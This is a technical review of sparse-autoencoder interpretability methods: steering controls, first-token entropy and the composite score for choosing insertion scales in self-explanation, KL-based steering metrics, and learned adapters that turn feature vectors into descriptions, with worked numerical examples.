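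With the three features, the standard detector flagged 21 of 36 responses to the everyday prompts (58.3%), compared with 2 of 120 for random directions (1.7%). The damage differed from Qwen's in that words about humans and the self filled the text, as in a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Steering in the opposite direction gave rates of 2.8% for the features and 5.0% for random directions, so the features' much higher rate appeared only in the original direction.

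One of the three features alone caused no flagged responses at +200, but its vector at that setting is much shorter than the combined vector. At +400, its vector is slightly longer than the combined one, and the detector flagged 38.9% of responses. These results therefore don't show that Gemma's damage depends on combining features.

The comparison is cleaner for Llama, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also ran a single feature at the same length as the sum of three. With negative steering, they flagged 20.8% of responses for three features, 12.5% for one and none for random directions. Lexical diversity was 0.30, 0.27 and 0.90, respectively. At equal length, then, a single feature degraded the responses about as much as three did, and random directions degraded them far less. With positive steering, the standard detector flagged only responses from the random directions (2.5%), but lexical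 diversity was 0.42 for three features, 0.79 for one and 0.94 for random directions. Of the three SAEs, only Llama's was trained on the same version of the model that they steered, so a mismatch between SAE and model can't explain the result.

### How demanding a random-direction control is

Other studies have also found that the effect of changing an activation depends on the direction of the change. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used 72 prompts that a model had failed. It moved the model's activation at one layer halfway towards the activation from a version of the prompt that the model had answered correctly. This corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random changes of the same length corrected 2.8%. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of SAE features and personas, found that 69% to 85% of random directions, depending on the layer, had no consistent effect across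 its prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features.

Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector under study. Comparing against them reveals little about vectors that point partly the same way. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes stronger baselines made from mixtures of real activations, which should be combinations of real features if the linear representation hypothesis holds. Similarly, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's unrelated triples are a better test than random directions of whether the original three features are special.

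Equal length also doesn't mean equal effect on the model's output. Luo and colleagues measure that effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small steps of length c along a direction v of length 1, the average divergence is

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.04 for one vector and 0.01 for another, the second needs twice the length to change the predictions equally. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the length of each control vector until its divergence on neutral prompts matches that of the real one.

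With Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's matching, the random directions on Gemma may have done less damage because they changed the predictions less. Geometry still wouldn't determine the damage, since the norm ratio and cosine didn't capture the difference in damage. But it's unclear whether the features on Gemma cause a special kind of damage or just change the predictions more per unit of length.

### From similarity to meaning

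Luo and colleagues' experiment also tests how well similarity between two directions predicts similarity in their effects. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the real vector with 960 control vectors at matched KL divergence. They made a third of the controls by randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within the real vector's example pairs. Some of these still pointed largely in the original direction. Among them, the cosine with the real vector had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect on behaviour. Only four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosines above 0.80.

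A high cosine between two steering vectors is therefore some evidence that they do similar things, at least for this behaviour and model, but a low cosine is much weaker evidence that they do different things. In the same experiment, nearly all the purely random directions had a cosine within 0.03 of zero with the real vector, yet 5% of them had effects above 2.35, compared with 4.23 for the real vector. The three Qwen features also had similar effects despite being nearly at right angles to one another.

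A vector's geometry also poorly predicts whether a model can report on it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied which injected concept vectors a model detects. Detection correlated only weakly with the vector's length (−0.15) and with its largest projection onto the logit of any token (0.09). Rotating undetected vectors towards the nearest token directions in the unembedding matrix didn't make the model detect them more often.

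Neither self-similarity nor the steered–unsteered cosine takes the description as an input, so changing a feature's description would leave both numbers the same. Self-similarity is also fixed before the model starts writing its answer, so two contradictory explanations of a feature sampled at the same scale have the same score. It can help a researcher decide which features to try and which answers to distrust, but it can't show which of two answers is faithful on either the input or the output side. To test the description itself with a cosine, a researcher would first have to convert it into a vector, as in methods that reconstruct an activation from text.

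## Entropy of the first answer token, and the composite score

Self-similarity keeps rising after a model's explanations become generic, so researchers can't use it to identify which scale is too high. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore added first-token entropy, which usually gets worse at high insertion scales, and combined the two into one score.

### What first-token entropy measures

With the feature direction inserted at scale s, the model gives each token t a probability p_s(t) of being the first token of its explanation. First-token entropy is

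H(s) = −Σ p_s(t) ln p_s(t)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. One pass over the prompt gives both this number and self-similarity, so a researcher can score a scale without generating any text.

Entropy is easier to picture as the exponential of H, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. An entropy of 1.6 nats corresponds to about 5 tokens, and 3.6 nats to about 37. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses a version of this number for whole texts, the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step.

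Kharlapenko and colleagues use the entropy of the first answer token to detect when the model is about to write a random or generic explanation. This entropy should be fairly low if the model has picked up a definite meaning.

The first token of a definition often carries little information about its content. The generic answer about "a word, phrase, or sequence of words" begins with "a", and so does "a give or gift", the misleading answer for the "Char" feature. If the model gives "a" a probability close to 1, the entropy is low, even though this may show only that a noun phrase comes next. A researcher could add "a" to the prompt and measure the entropy of the next token, but this would force a noun definition on features that stand for verbs or adjectives.

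### The dip at middle scales

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that entropy tended to grow at high scales and often had a local minimum at scales between 30 and 50. This minimum frequently coincided with the best scale for the explanation. They illustrate the pattern with a feature for "cute" and "adorable" and another for "collection".

The lowest entropy overall was usually at a smaller scale, and sometimes at scale 0, where the procedure replaces the activation at X with a vector of zeros. The model then receives the same input for every feature, so low entropy reflects only the prompt, which makes the start of a definition highly predictable. Minimising entropy alone would therefore sometimes select scale 0, even though no feature is present there.

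If entropy is lowest at a scale of 0 and dips again at 30 to 50, it must peak somewhere in between. One possible reason is that the prompt and the feature make different first words likely. Suppose the prompt alone gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and "to" 0.1, and a strong enough feature reverses these values. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.33 nats, but halfway between them the two words are equally likely and the entropy is 0.69 nats. The dip would then mark the scale at which the feature, rather than the prompt, mostly determines the first word. This explanation is a guess, and the experiments don't test it.

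### The mutual-information argument

Kharlapenko and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer low entropy. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let F be a feature drawn at random from some set, and T the first token of the model's answer. Then

H(T|F) = H(T) − I(T;F)

H(T) is the entropy of the first token when the feature is unknown, H(T|F) is the average entropy once the feature is known, and I(T;F) is the mutual information between the token and the feature. If the model explains the features correctly, its first token should depend on the feature, so I(T;F) should be above zero rather than close to zero, as it should be when the model ignores the features. H(T|F) should therefore be lower when the explanations are relevant.

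They call this argument "highly speculative". They think the theory is correct, but preliminary experiments suggested that it was weak, and they say readers can safely ignore it.

H(T|F) is an average over features, but a researcher choosing a scale has the entropy of only one feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore assume that the features in the set have similar entropies. Even then, low entropy implies high mutual information only if H(T) stays the same, and H(T) can change with the scale.

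An invented example with four features and four possible first tokens shows the difference. At a low scale, the features have no effect, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 for every feature. At a higher scale, each feature gives a different token a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each.

| | Low scale | Higher scale |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy for each feature, and so H(T\|F) | 0.29 | 0.94 |
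| H(T), pooled over the features | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Mutual information I(T;F) | 0 | 0.45 |

All four features have the same entropy at each scale, so the assumption of similar entropies holds. But the low scale still scores better on entropy, even though the answer there can't reflect the feature. This actually happens at scale 0, where every feature produces the same prediction, so the mutual information is exactly zero.

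There is a version of the measure for single features that would avoid this mistake. It is the KL divergence between the prediction for one feature and the pooled prediction for all of them:

KL(p_f ‖ p) = Σ p_f(t) ln [p_f(t) / p(t)]

Its average over the features equals the mutual information. In the example, every feature scores 0 at the low scale and 0.45 at the higher one, so this measure would favour the higher scale. A researcher would need to run many features at each scale to calculate the pooled prediction, but still only one pass over the prompt per feature at each scale.

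### A confident wrong answer

Entropy doesn't depend on which token is likely, so it can't distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. Suppose the "compile" feature leads the model to assign "gather" a probability of 0.7 and "divide", "paint" and "sleep" 0.1 each. If "gather" and "divide" swap probabilities, the model will probably give nearly the opposite of the right meaning, but the entropy will still be 0.94 nats.

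Mutual information has the same weakness, because it measures how much the model's answer depends on the feature, not whether the answer describes the feature correctly. If each of the four features in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.7 to the next feature's token instead of its own, every explanation would probably be wrong, but the mutual information would still be 0.45.

Pepper and colleagues describe fluent wrong answers at badly chosen scales. This suggests that confident errors are a practical problem, although a confident tone isn't the same as low first-token entropy.

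### The composite score

Entropy can detect the loss of meaning at high scales that self-similarity misses, while self-similarity is low at the small scales where entropy can be misleading. Kharlapenko and colleagues combine them in a weighted difference:

composite(s) = w · self-similarity(s) − (1 − w) · entropy(s)

They write α for the weight, but this report uses w to avoid confusion with the steering strength. They normalise both measures before taking the difference because the raw values differ so much in size. (Their instructions mention normalising "cross-entropy", but the formula uses entropy.) In a plot for the "Char" feature, they divide each measure by its maximum over the scales tested.

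The next table applies this to four scales with invented measurements. The largest self-similarity is 0.020 and the largest entropy is 3.6.

| Scale | Self-similarity | Divided by 0.020 | Entropy | Divided by 3.6 | Composite, w = 0.5 | Composite, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.56 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.44 | **0.08** | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
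| 100 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | **0.40** |

At scale 30 with w = 0.5, for example, the composite is 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.08. For any weight below about 0.53, the composite is highest at scale 30, where entropy is lowest. It is highest at scale 50 for weights from there to about 0.63, and at scale 100 for larger weights. Self-similarity is highest at scale 100, but the explanation there is probably generic. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't tune the weight extensively.

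The choice also depends on which other scales the researcher tests. Suppose we add scale 200 to the example, with a self-similarity of 0.021 and an entropy of 6.0. Its composite is 0 at w = 0.5, but adding it changes both maxima, which raises the composite to 0.15 at scale 30 and 0.18 at scale 50. The best scale is now 50 instead of 30, although neither scale's measurements have changed. Dividing by a larger maximum entropy shrinks the entropy differences between the original scales, so self-similarity has more influence on the result.

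Dividing by each feature's own maximum also removes the strength of the signal. If a feature's self-similarity peaked at 0.002 instead of 0.020 but its curve had the same shape, the normalised values would be identical. Even features that the model can't explain at any scale have a highest-scoring scale, so the composite can't replace the separate threshold on raw self-similarity.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the composite ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure alone. They consider it a decent baseline and suggest that a peak-finding algorithm might do better. Such an algorithm could find the dip in entropy directly, and dividing the curve by its maximum wouldn't move the dip.

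### Scoring scales instead of explanations

Like self-similarity, first-token entropy is fixed before the model writes any of its explanation, so the composite score ranks scales, not explanations. This is easy to miss if a researcher always takes the most likely next token, because each scale then produces only one explanation. But if the model samples ten explanations of the "compile" feature at scale 30, and six are "to put together" and four are "to take apart", all ten have the same composite score, whatever the weight or normalisation.

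The relevancy score from *SelfIE* depends on the text, so it can differ between "to put together" and "to take apart". However, it measures how much the activation influences the answer, not whether the answer is true.

Another approach is to generate explanations at several scales and score each one. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes untrained self-explanation as a baseline, with the vector inserted at the embedding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Because the method is sensitive to scale, the paper reports results for the best explanation across scales. This gives the baseline an advantage that a user of the composite score doesn't have, since choosing the best explanation requires a way to score the explanations themselves.

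### Measures with a reference distribution

Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their entropy measure as similar to surprisal in *Patchscopes*, but surprisal compares the model's answer with a reference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to know how early in its layers a model settles on its next token. They took an activation from an intermediate layer, used it to estimate the model's final prediction, and compared the estimate with what the model actually predicted:

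surprisal = −log p(t*)

Here t* is the most likely token in the estimate, and p is the model's actual output distribution. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.1. Using natural logarithms, an estimate that puts 95% on "Lyon" has a surprisal of 2.30, while one that puts 95% on "Paris" has a surprisal of 0.36. The two estimates can have the same entropy, so only surprisal shows the error.

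Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted the activation into a prompt that repeats tokens, with examples of the form "token → token". They compared this with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the intermediate activation, and the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear transformation. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the repetition prompt consistently gave the best estimates from layer 10 onwards, measured by both surprisal and the share of top tokens that matched. All three methods did worse in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly better than the other two, which were about equal.

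This comparison works because the activation came from a real prompt, so it can be checked against the model's own prediction for that prompt. A feature direction comes from an SAE's weights, not from a prompt, so there is no such prediction to compare with.

Kharlapenko and colleagues did try a cross-entropy measure that compared the prediction for the feature with the prediction for an average token embedding. It behaved much like entropy in most cases, and they didn't find it very useful. The definition of cross-entropy suggests why. If p is the prediction for the feature and q the one for the average embedding, then

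−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The measure already contains the entropy of p, plus a KL term, at least if the average is over p and not q. If the KL term varies little across scales, the measure will follow entropy. A researcher could subtract the entropy and keep only the KL term, which measures how far the feature moves the prediction from the one for an average token. That might be more useful, but it still wouldn't distinguish a correct change from an incorrect one.

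### Choosing features by token confidence

Changes in the next-token distribution can also help researchers choose which features to steer with. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a measure called Δ Token Confidence. For the k most likely tokens in a distribution p, they define token confidence as

C_k(p) = −(1/k) Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest probability. Despite its name, a lower value means that the model is more confident. They then subtract the value without steering from the value with one feature amplified:

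ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

In their experiments, k is 1, so ΔC depends only on the top token's probability. They measure ΔC after the neutral phrase "From my experience,". If amplifying a feature raises the highest probability from 0.2 to 0.6, ΔC is ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. If the highest probability instead falls to 0.05, ΔC is +1.39. They choose features with large changes in either direction.

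Like entropy, this measure doesn't depend on which token is most likely. A feature that replaced "the" at probability 0.6 with "coffee" at 0.6 would have a ΔC of 0, so the method would miss it. The description of the method also has a gap, because amplifying a feature by multiplying its activity by 10 would do nothing to a feature that is inactive on the phrase.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models. They took 100 features from each SAE and had a judge model separately rate the steered text's concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. They compared their selection with Arad and colleagues' output score, an earlier measure of how well a feature steers the model's output.

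| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ Token Confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Token confidence did best on all three models, with an average gain of about 30% over the best existing method, but the reported average is 52.52%. The researchers may have averaged the gains differently, such as across individual SAEs. The comparison could also favour their method because they tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE. One option was to take only the most extreme feature in each direction, and with so few features, one lucky result can make a subset look much better than it is.

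Features that steer well don't necessarily have good descriptions. Wang and colleagues also measured each SAE's interpretability by how well descriptions of its features predicted when they activate. This score had almost no relation to the percentage gain in steering score from selecting features (Kendall's τ = −0.07). They conclude that, for the most effective features, interpretability has little to do with steering performance. The correlation doesn't fully support this conclusion, because an SAE with a poor steering score before selection can more easily show a large percentage gain. They would need to compare interpretability with the steering scores after selection.

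### Branching factor and KL divergence in steering

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tested whether entropy and KL divergence can show that steering has succeeded. They steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings. They prompted the models with "I think" and examined the first 30 tokens of each response. They used both SAE features and vectors from contrasting examples, and applied them either by addition or by a rotation that kept the activation's length. Two judge models rated each text for the concept and for coherence, and the steering score is the product of these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

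Their branching factor is exp(H) at each step, calculated over only the most likely tokens and averaged over the steps so far. They expect successful steering to preserve or increase it, because a fall could mean that the model's output is collapsing. In one example, which used an SAE vector for London in the smaller model, the branching factor rose clearly with strength under rotation but not under addition. The best steering score was 0.24 with rotation and 0.06 with addition.

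The composite score for self-explanation instead penalises high entropy. Both choices can be reasonable because the tasks differ. The prompt "I think" has many good continuations, and when steering is very strong, a few tokens dominate the prediction, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed. A request to define one word has far fewer good openings, so high entropy more likely means that the model has no particular meaning to report.

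Even in steering, higher entropy isn't always good. It can come from new words that fit the concept or from a prediction that has simply become flatter. To tell these apart, Jafari and colleagues use a difference of two KL divergences:

Diff = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

All three distributions come from applying the unembedding to a vector: p from the activation before steering, p̂ from the activation after steering, and q from the steering vector itself. A positive difference means steering moved the prediction towards the tokens the vector promotes.

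Suppose q gives three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and p gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The KL difference is 1.30 if steering changes the prediction to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but 0.26 if steering changes it to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Both predictions have the same entropy and branching factor, but their KL differences vary because the KL difference depends on which tokens gained probability.

Jafari and colleagues give a real example of such a pair, steering the larger model towards Christianity with the same contrast vector both times. Rotation at a strength of 100 scored 0.22, and addition at a strength of 260 scored 0.11. The branching factor followed nearly the same course in both, but only rotation moved the prediction noticeably closer to q. They chose this pair to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often KL divergence separates better steering from worse.

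Their broader test used 1,152 combinations of model, concept, vector, method and strength. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the steering score from the strength and from summary statistics of the branching factor and KL divergence. It explained 47% of the variance in one judge's scores and 54% in the other's on combinations held out of training. Strength alone may account for part of this, since it affects both the concept and coherence. They don't report a comparison with a model that uses only strength.

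The highest attention probability just after the steered layer also had a correlation of about 0.7 with the judges' coherence ratings. This is a promising sign that internal signals can detect incoherent text, but all the results come from one model family and nine concepts, and they rely on judge models rather than human ratings. The judges ranked texts similarly but used the scale differently, with average scores of 0.22 and 0.40.

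Unlike entropy, the KL difference has a reference, but that reference is the steering vector itself. If a vector named "Christianity" actually represented weddings, successful steering would move the model's predictions towards wedding words, and the KL difference would still be positive. The vector's name doesn't affect the KL difference, but it does affect the judges' ratings, because the judges look for the named concept in the text.

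### KL divergence as a cost

Other researchers use KL divergence to measure the side effects of steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at the same small KL divergence, much as Luo and colleagues did with their control vectors. Because KL divergence grows with the square of a small push, the paper interpolates linearly in its square root to estimate the steering effect between two measured strengths. For example, suppose the effect is 0.3 at a KL divergence of 0.0009 and 0.5 at 0.0025. The square roots are 0.03 and 0.05. A budget of 0.0016 has a square root of 0.04, halfway between them, so the estimated effect is 0.4. The paper's actual budgets for truthfulness and sentiment in three models were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

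*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) treats a much larger KL divergence between the original and steered predictions, 12, as a reason to reject a steering result. At that value, steering had disrupted the output too much for any target answer to remain. A lower value doesn't show that steering worked.

They also use the veto to adjust the steering multiplier M. They measure KL divergence at M = 20, and if it is 12 or more, they take another measurement and fit a straight line, KL = aM + b. They then rerun the test at 80% of the multiplier where the line crosses 12, rounded down. With a = 0.5 and b = 4, the KL divergence at M = 20 is 14, the line crosses 12 at M = 16, and the new multiplier is 12. The method doesn't work if b is above 12. When they tried to steer from Hawaii to Oklahoma, b was 13.69, so they stopped testing that pair.

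### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a full response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. After the model has generated a few tokens, they compare its activations with and without steering across layers and token positions, and a set of decision trees makes the prediction from these comparisons. On concepts absent from training, the classifier's macro-F1 score was about 0.7. This score averages performance over the three classes, penalizing both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

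The researchers then used the classifier to search for a good steering strength. The search found nearly optimal strengths with a small fraction of the usual computation, because the model didn't have to write a full response at every strength. The classifier learned from labels that depend on the concept's name, but its inputs are comparisons of activations, so renaming a vector wouldn't change the classifier's prediction.

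## How accurate the explanations are with searched and learned scales

The composite score reduces a feature's explanations to a short list, which may not contain a correct one. In 2024, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to measure how often it does by comparing self-explanations with existing auto-interp descriptions. Since then, several groups have trained models or small add-ons to turn vectors into descriptions, so that the results depend less on finding the right scale.

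### The 2024 comparison with auto-interp

Kharlapenko and colleagues took half of the features in a layer-6 SAE for Gemma 2B and generated 32 explanations of each, at scales from 0 to 200. They removed features whose self-similarity stayed low at every scale. Llama 70B judged whether the remaining explanations agreed with the auto-interp descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. The agreement rate was about 51% with all 32 explanations and about 54% with only the three that the composite score ranked highest.

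Surprisingly, three explanations did better than the 32 they came from. If one matching explanation had satisfied the judge, removing the other 29 could have raised the rate only through noise. The judge was probably weighing the explanations together, so the bad ones at extreme scales counted against the good ones. The three-point gain suggests that the composite removes more bad explanations than good ones, but it doesn't show how often the top-ranked explanation is right.

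The researchers then read 100 randomly chosen features for which the judge, using all 32 explanations, had found a disagreement. Self-explanation often gives a word's meaning without the word itself, as with the "compile" feature, so they read the cases twice, once accepting such answers and once applying a stricter standard.

| Verdict on the 100 disagreements | Forgiving reading | Stricter reading |
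|---|---|---|
| Only self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only auto-interp correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right answer not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Under lenient grading, self-explanation was correct for 68 features and auto-interp for 44. Under stricter grading, the totals were 59 and 60. Self-explanation's lead therefore depends on how much credit a paraphrase gets. The stricter standard was supposed to affect only self-explanation, but auto-interp's total rose by 16. The two gradings must differ in more than strictness, so none of these totals is very precise.

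In both readings, more than a third of the supposed disagreements were features that both methods had explained correctly. If that proportion holds for all the disagreements, the real agreement rate with 32 explanations was closer to 70% than 51%. That estimate assumes the judge was right whenever it found agreement, which the researchers didn't check.

Because the sample contains only disagreements, it can't be used to calculate the overall accuracy of either method. If both methods were right about every feature on which they agreed, self-explanation would be correct in the forgiving reading for 51% of features plus 68% of the other 49%, or about 84%. If both were wrong about a fifth of the features on which they agreed, the figure would be about 74%. The sample is more useful for comparing the methods, since two descriptions that really agree are usually right or wrong together. Across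 all features, self-explanation would lead auto-interp by about 12 percentage points in the forgiving reading and be level with it in the stricter one.

The auto-interp descriptions were also weak. Neuronpedia gave GPT-3.5 only a few of the texts that most strongly activated each feature, and a better model with more texts might have avoided many of the errors. Agreement with such a description therefore isn't good evidence that an explanation is accurate. The self-similarity filter gave self-explanation a further advantage because it removed features that the method was likely to get wrong, and auto-interp had no equivalent filter. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that self-explanation may be at least as accurate as auto-interp, but their results support this only for these descriptions and the features that passed the filter.

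### An adapter in place of a hand-set scale

In February 2026, Pepper and colleagues proposed learning the transformation that a vector goes through before insertion. They keep the language model frozen and train only a small function, called an adapter. Its simplest effective form is

f(h) = αh + b

where h is the feature direction scaled to length 1, α is a learned number and b is a learned bias vector. Here α is an insertion scale, not a steering strength. The same α and b apply to every feature. Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so its adapter has 4,097 parameters. Untrained self-explanation is the special case in which b is zero and the researcher chooses α.

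Training requires vectors paired with known labels. For each pair, the researchers insert f(h) at the embedding layer of the self-explanation prompt and adjust α and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss on the tokens of the correct label. Some pairs are SAE features with auto-interp labels, including 45,418 from an SAE released by Goodfire. Others come from 49,637 Wikipedia topics. To make a topic's vector, the researchers record the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas" and subtract the average over all topics. Claude wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic as labels.

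The next table gives the loss on held-out features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the label's tokens.

| Adapter | Parameters | Loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, f(h) = h | 0 | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 17% |
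| Scale, bias and low-rank matrix | 528,000 | 1.62 | 20% |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 17% |

The matrices let an adapter treat some directions differently from others. A low-rank matrix can do this only to a limited extent, and it helped a little. The full matrix largely memorised its training pairs, and its loss on them was 0.64.

Learning a scale reduced the loss by 0.29, and adding a bias reduced it by another 2.75. Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of their best adapter's improvement to the bias. On a Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, a learned scale alone reduced the loss only from 5.382 to 5.377, while adding the bias reduced it to 1.960.

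The scale-only adapter uses one α for all features, but Kharlapenko and colleagues had found that different features need different scales. We would therefore expect one shared scale to bring only a small improvement, so these numbers don't rule out scale as the main source of error.

The loss also measures how well the model predicts the wording of a label. Auto-interp labels are often short phrases beginning with "references to", and a model asked for a definition is unlikely to start that way. A bias can make the model use this style for all features without improving its interpretation of h.

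### What the bias contributes

Inserting a vector of zeros shows the effect of the bias alone, because f(0) = b. The model still answered as if there were a feature to describe. With an adapter trained on Llama Scope labels, its answer was "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With one trained on Wikipedia topics, it described the Russian composer who wrote *Eugene Onegin*.

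In another experiment, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on Goodfire labels converted to capital letters. They then multiplied the feature direction by various scales on top of the learned α and kept the bias fixed. They tested each description with generation scoring. The model wrote very short conversations that fit the description, and they counted a hit if the feature was active on any token after the start marker.

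| Scale | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

At low scales the bias dominates, so the descriptions have the right style but poor content. One example is the event-handler feature that untrained self-explanation had described as a mound of earth. At a scale of 0.5, the description was in capitals and was about explaining "a new concept or feature". At 1.3 and 2.1, it correctly named event handling and callbacks. At 5.5, it was no longer in capitals and described a preposition.

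Scale still matters with an adapter, but partly for a different reason. When the adapter adds a bias b of fixed length, changing the scale α changes the direction of the inserted vector, so scale affects even the first block. If αh and b have equal lengths and are at right angles, their sum lies 45 degrees from the feature direction, and doubling α reduces this angle to about 27 degrees.

### How often the adapter's descriptions work

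Generation scoring is better evidence than the loss because it doesn't reward a description for sounding like a label. The next table shows the average hit rate on held-out features. Each adapter has a scale and a bias, trained on labels from the same collection of SAEs. Every method had six attempts per feature, and only the best one counts.

| Description | Llama 8B, Llama Scope | Llama 8B, Goodfire | Llama 70B, Goodfire | Gemma 2 9B |
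|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 49.2% | 62.8% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| Untrained self-explanation | 31.3% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 31.4% |
| Auto-interp label, six times | 41.9% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 39.7% |
| Auto-interp label and five paraphrases | 44.7% | 62.2% | 63.4% | 43.2% |

The adapter beat untrained self-explanation by 11 to 22 percentage points, even though both methods could try six scales. This shows more directly than the loss that a coarse search over scales can't remove all the errors. Pepper and colleagues chose the six scales for each method from a grid of values between 0.1 and 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before. A finer search might narrow the gap, particularly for features that the model can explain only within a small range of scales.

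The results against the training labels are less consistent. The adapter beat the paraphrased labels by 8 points on the 70B model, roughly tied with them on the Goodfire features of the 8B model, and did slightly worse on Gemma. The researchers explain the better results by comparing the adapter to a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points used to fit it. An adapter learns from thousands of labels, so errors in individual labels can partly cancel out.

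The researchers chose the event-handler feature as an extreme example of the contrast between a training label and the adapter's descriptions. Its label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features share, and only 2% of the texts written from it activated the feature. The adapter's descriptions at three scales scored between 98% and 100%. Corrections this large are rare. For 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features (about 1%) and 87 of 3,243 Llama Scope features (about 3%), no text written from any version of the label activated the feature, while all ten texts from one of the adapter's descriptions did.

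The auto-interp labels scored slightly higher on detection scoring, the excerpt-prediction test that Paulo and colleagues use. On Llama Scope features, the labels had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.821, compared with 0.814 for the adapter with a low-rank matrix, 0.794 for the simple adapter and 0.684 for untrained self-explanation. Auto-interp has an advantage on this test because its labels come from activating excerpts. Generation scoring has a different bias, because a description of only one of several things a feature responds to can still get a perfect hit rate.

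The simple adapter also had a higher hit rate than the one with a low-rank matrix on all three Llama tests, including 71.4% against 68.3% on the 70B model. The added matrix had reduced the loss on Llama Scope, so an adapter that predicts the label's wording more accurately doesn't necessarily produce more accurate descriptions.

One adapter can serve many layers. Pepper and colleagues trained a single adapter, with one α and one b, on features from all 32 layers of the Llama 8B model. Its hit rate was 65.7%, compared with 64.7% for separate adapters and 41.0% without training. Adapters transfer less reliably between kinds of vector. On Llama Scope features, a simple adapter trained on Wikipedia topics reached 41.1%, better than no training, but one with a full matrix reached only 23.4%. On Gemma's SAE features, all three adapters trained on Wikipedia topics did worse than untrained self-explanation.

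### Choosing the best of six with the evaluation score

The researchers pick each feature's best attempt using the same score they report. This inflates the results, because some attempts score highest by luck. Suppose a method produces six descriptions of a feature, and half of the texts written from each description activate the feature. If the researchers test each description on ten texts and keep the highest score, the average result will be about 70%, not 50%.

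The baselines get the same number of attempts, which makes the comparison fairer. But repeating one label six times helps only by chance, while six scales can produce six different interpretations of the feature. Paraphrasing the label raised the 70B score from 54.8% to 63.4%, so varied wording alone helps. But the paraphrases keep the original label's meaning, so if the label is wrong, they will usually be wrong too. Some of the adapter's remaining lead may come from having several distinct guesses.

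In the experiment with capital letters, choosing the best of six scales for each feature gave a hit rate of 61.7%, compared with 42.8% for the best single scale. A researcher could make the same selection in practice, because generation scoring needs only the model and the SAE. They would have to write texts for all six descriptions, run them through the model and SAE, and then test the best description on new texts to get an unbiased score. Using the composite score would take less work, but Pepper and colleagues don't test it as a way to choose among an adapter's scales.

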